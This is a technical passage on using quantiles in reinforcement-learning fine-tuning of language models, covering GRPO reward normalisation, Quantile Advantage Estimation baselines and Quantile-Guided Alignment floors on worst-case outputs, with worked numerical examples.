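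Ranking right-or-wrong rewards before GRPO has no effect. GRPO normalizes rewards by their mean and standard deviation, so any two distinct values become the same two advantages, whether they start as 0 and 1 or as 0.75 and 1. The choice of tie convention, which is so important for QRPO, therefore makes no difference here. Quantiles can influence this kind of training only if they enter somewhere other than the reward.

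### A quantile as the baseline

Quantile Advantage Estimation, a method from 2025, uses a chosen quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline it subtracts, where GRPO uses the mean. In the five-response example, the median is 0.4 and E's score doesn't affect it, so D has a positive advantage even though the rewards themselves are unranked.

When rewards are either 0 or 1, a quantile of the group's rewards is also 0 or 1. Suppose the baseline is the 0.4 quantile and the group has ten responses. If three are correct, the lowest 40 per cent of the rewards are all 0, so the baseline is 0. The three correct answers then have a positive advantage and the seven wrong ones have zero advantage. If eight are correct, the baseline is 1, so the correct answers have zero advantage and the two wrong ones have a negative advantage. The policy therefore learns only from correct answers when the pass rate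 is below about 60 per cent, and only from wrong answers when it is above that. A higher quantile lowers the pass rate at which this switch happens.

When the responses are sampled from the current policy, changing the baseline leaves the average update the same, or nearly the same if the baseline is a quantile of a large group. Any benefit would therefore have to come from less noise in the updates or from how they interact with clipping and repeated passes over a batch. If every response's gradient had the same size, the mean would give the least noisy updates, and at a pass rate of 25 per cent a baseline of 0 would make the average squared update a third larger than the mean would. Real gradients differ in size, so only experiments can settle the comparison.

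### Setting a floor under the worst responses

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses quantiles for a different purpose, to address rare but catastrophic outputs such as a harmful conversation or insecure code. Training that maximises the average reward can neglect these, because a few terrible responses hardly affect the average. The paper's method, Quantile-Guided Alignment, lets a developer request improvements at one or more quantiles of the policy's reward distribution, for one or more kinds of reward. It adds terms to the reward to enforce these requests and otherwise leaves the usual training procedure unchanged.

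A reward can enforce a minimum value for a quantile because such a minimum limits the share of responses that score below it. Requiring the 5th percentile to be at least c means that no more than 5 per cent of responses may score below c. Training can approach this by giving a bonus λ to every response that scores at least c and raising λ until the share below c is small enough.

Suppose 20 per cent of the reference model's responses score below c, and ignore the ordinary reward. The odds of reaching c are 4 to 1 and need to become 19 to 1, an increase by a factor of 4.75. In the KL-regularised optimum, a bonus of λ multiplies the odds by exp(λ/β), so at β = 0.1 the bonus must be 0.1 × log 4.75, or 0.16. The resulting policy has a reverse KL divergence of 0.09, compared with 1.3 for QRPO's optimum at the same β. Removing most of a bad tail requires little divergence from the reference model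 when the tail is a modest share of the output, because the policy can leave the relative probabilities of all its acceptable responses unchanged.

In experiments on conversation and code generation, Wang and colleagues report that their method significantly improved quality at the quantiles they targeted and maintained overall performance. QRPO cannot impose this kind of requirement, because a floor at c needs scores that are comparable across prompts, and ranking the scores discards their absolute values.
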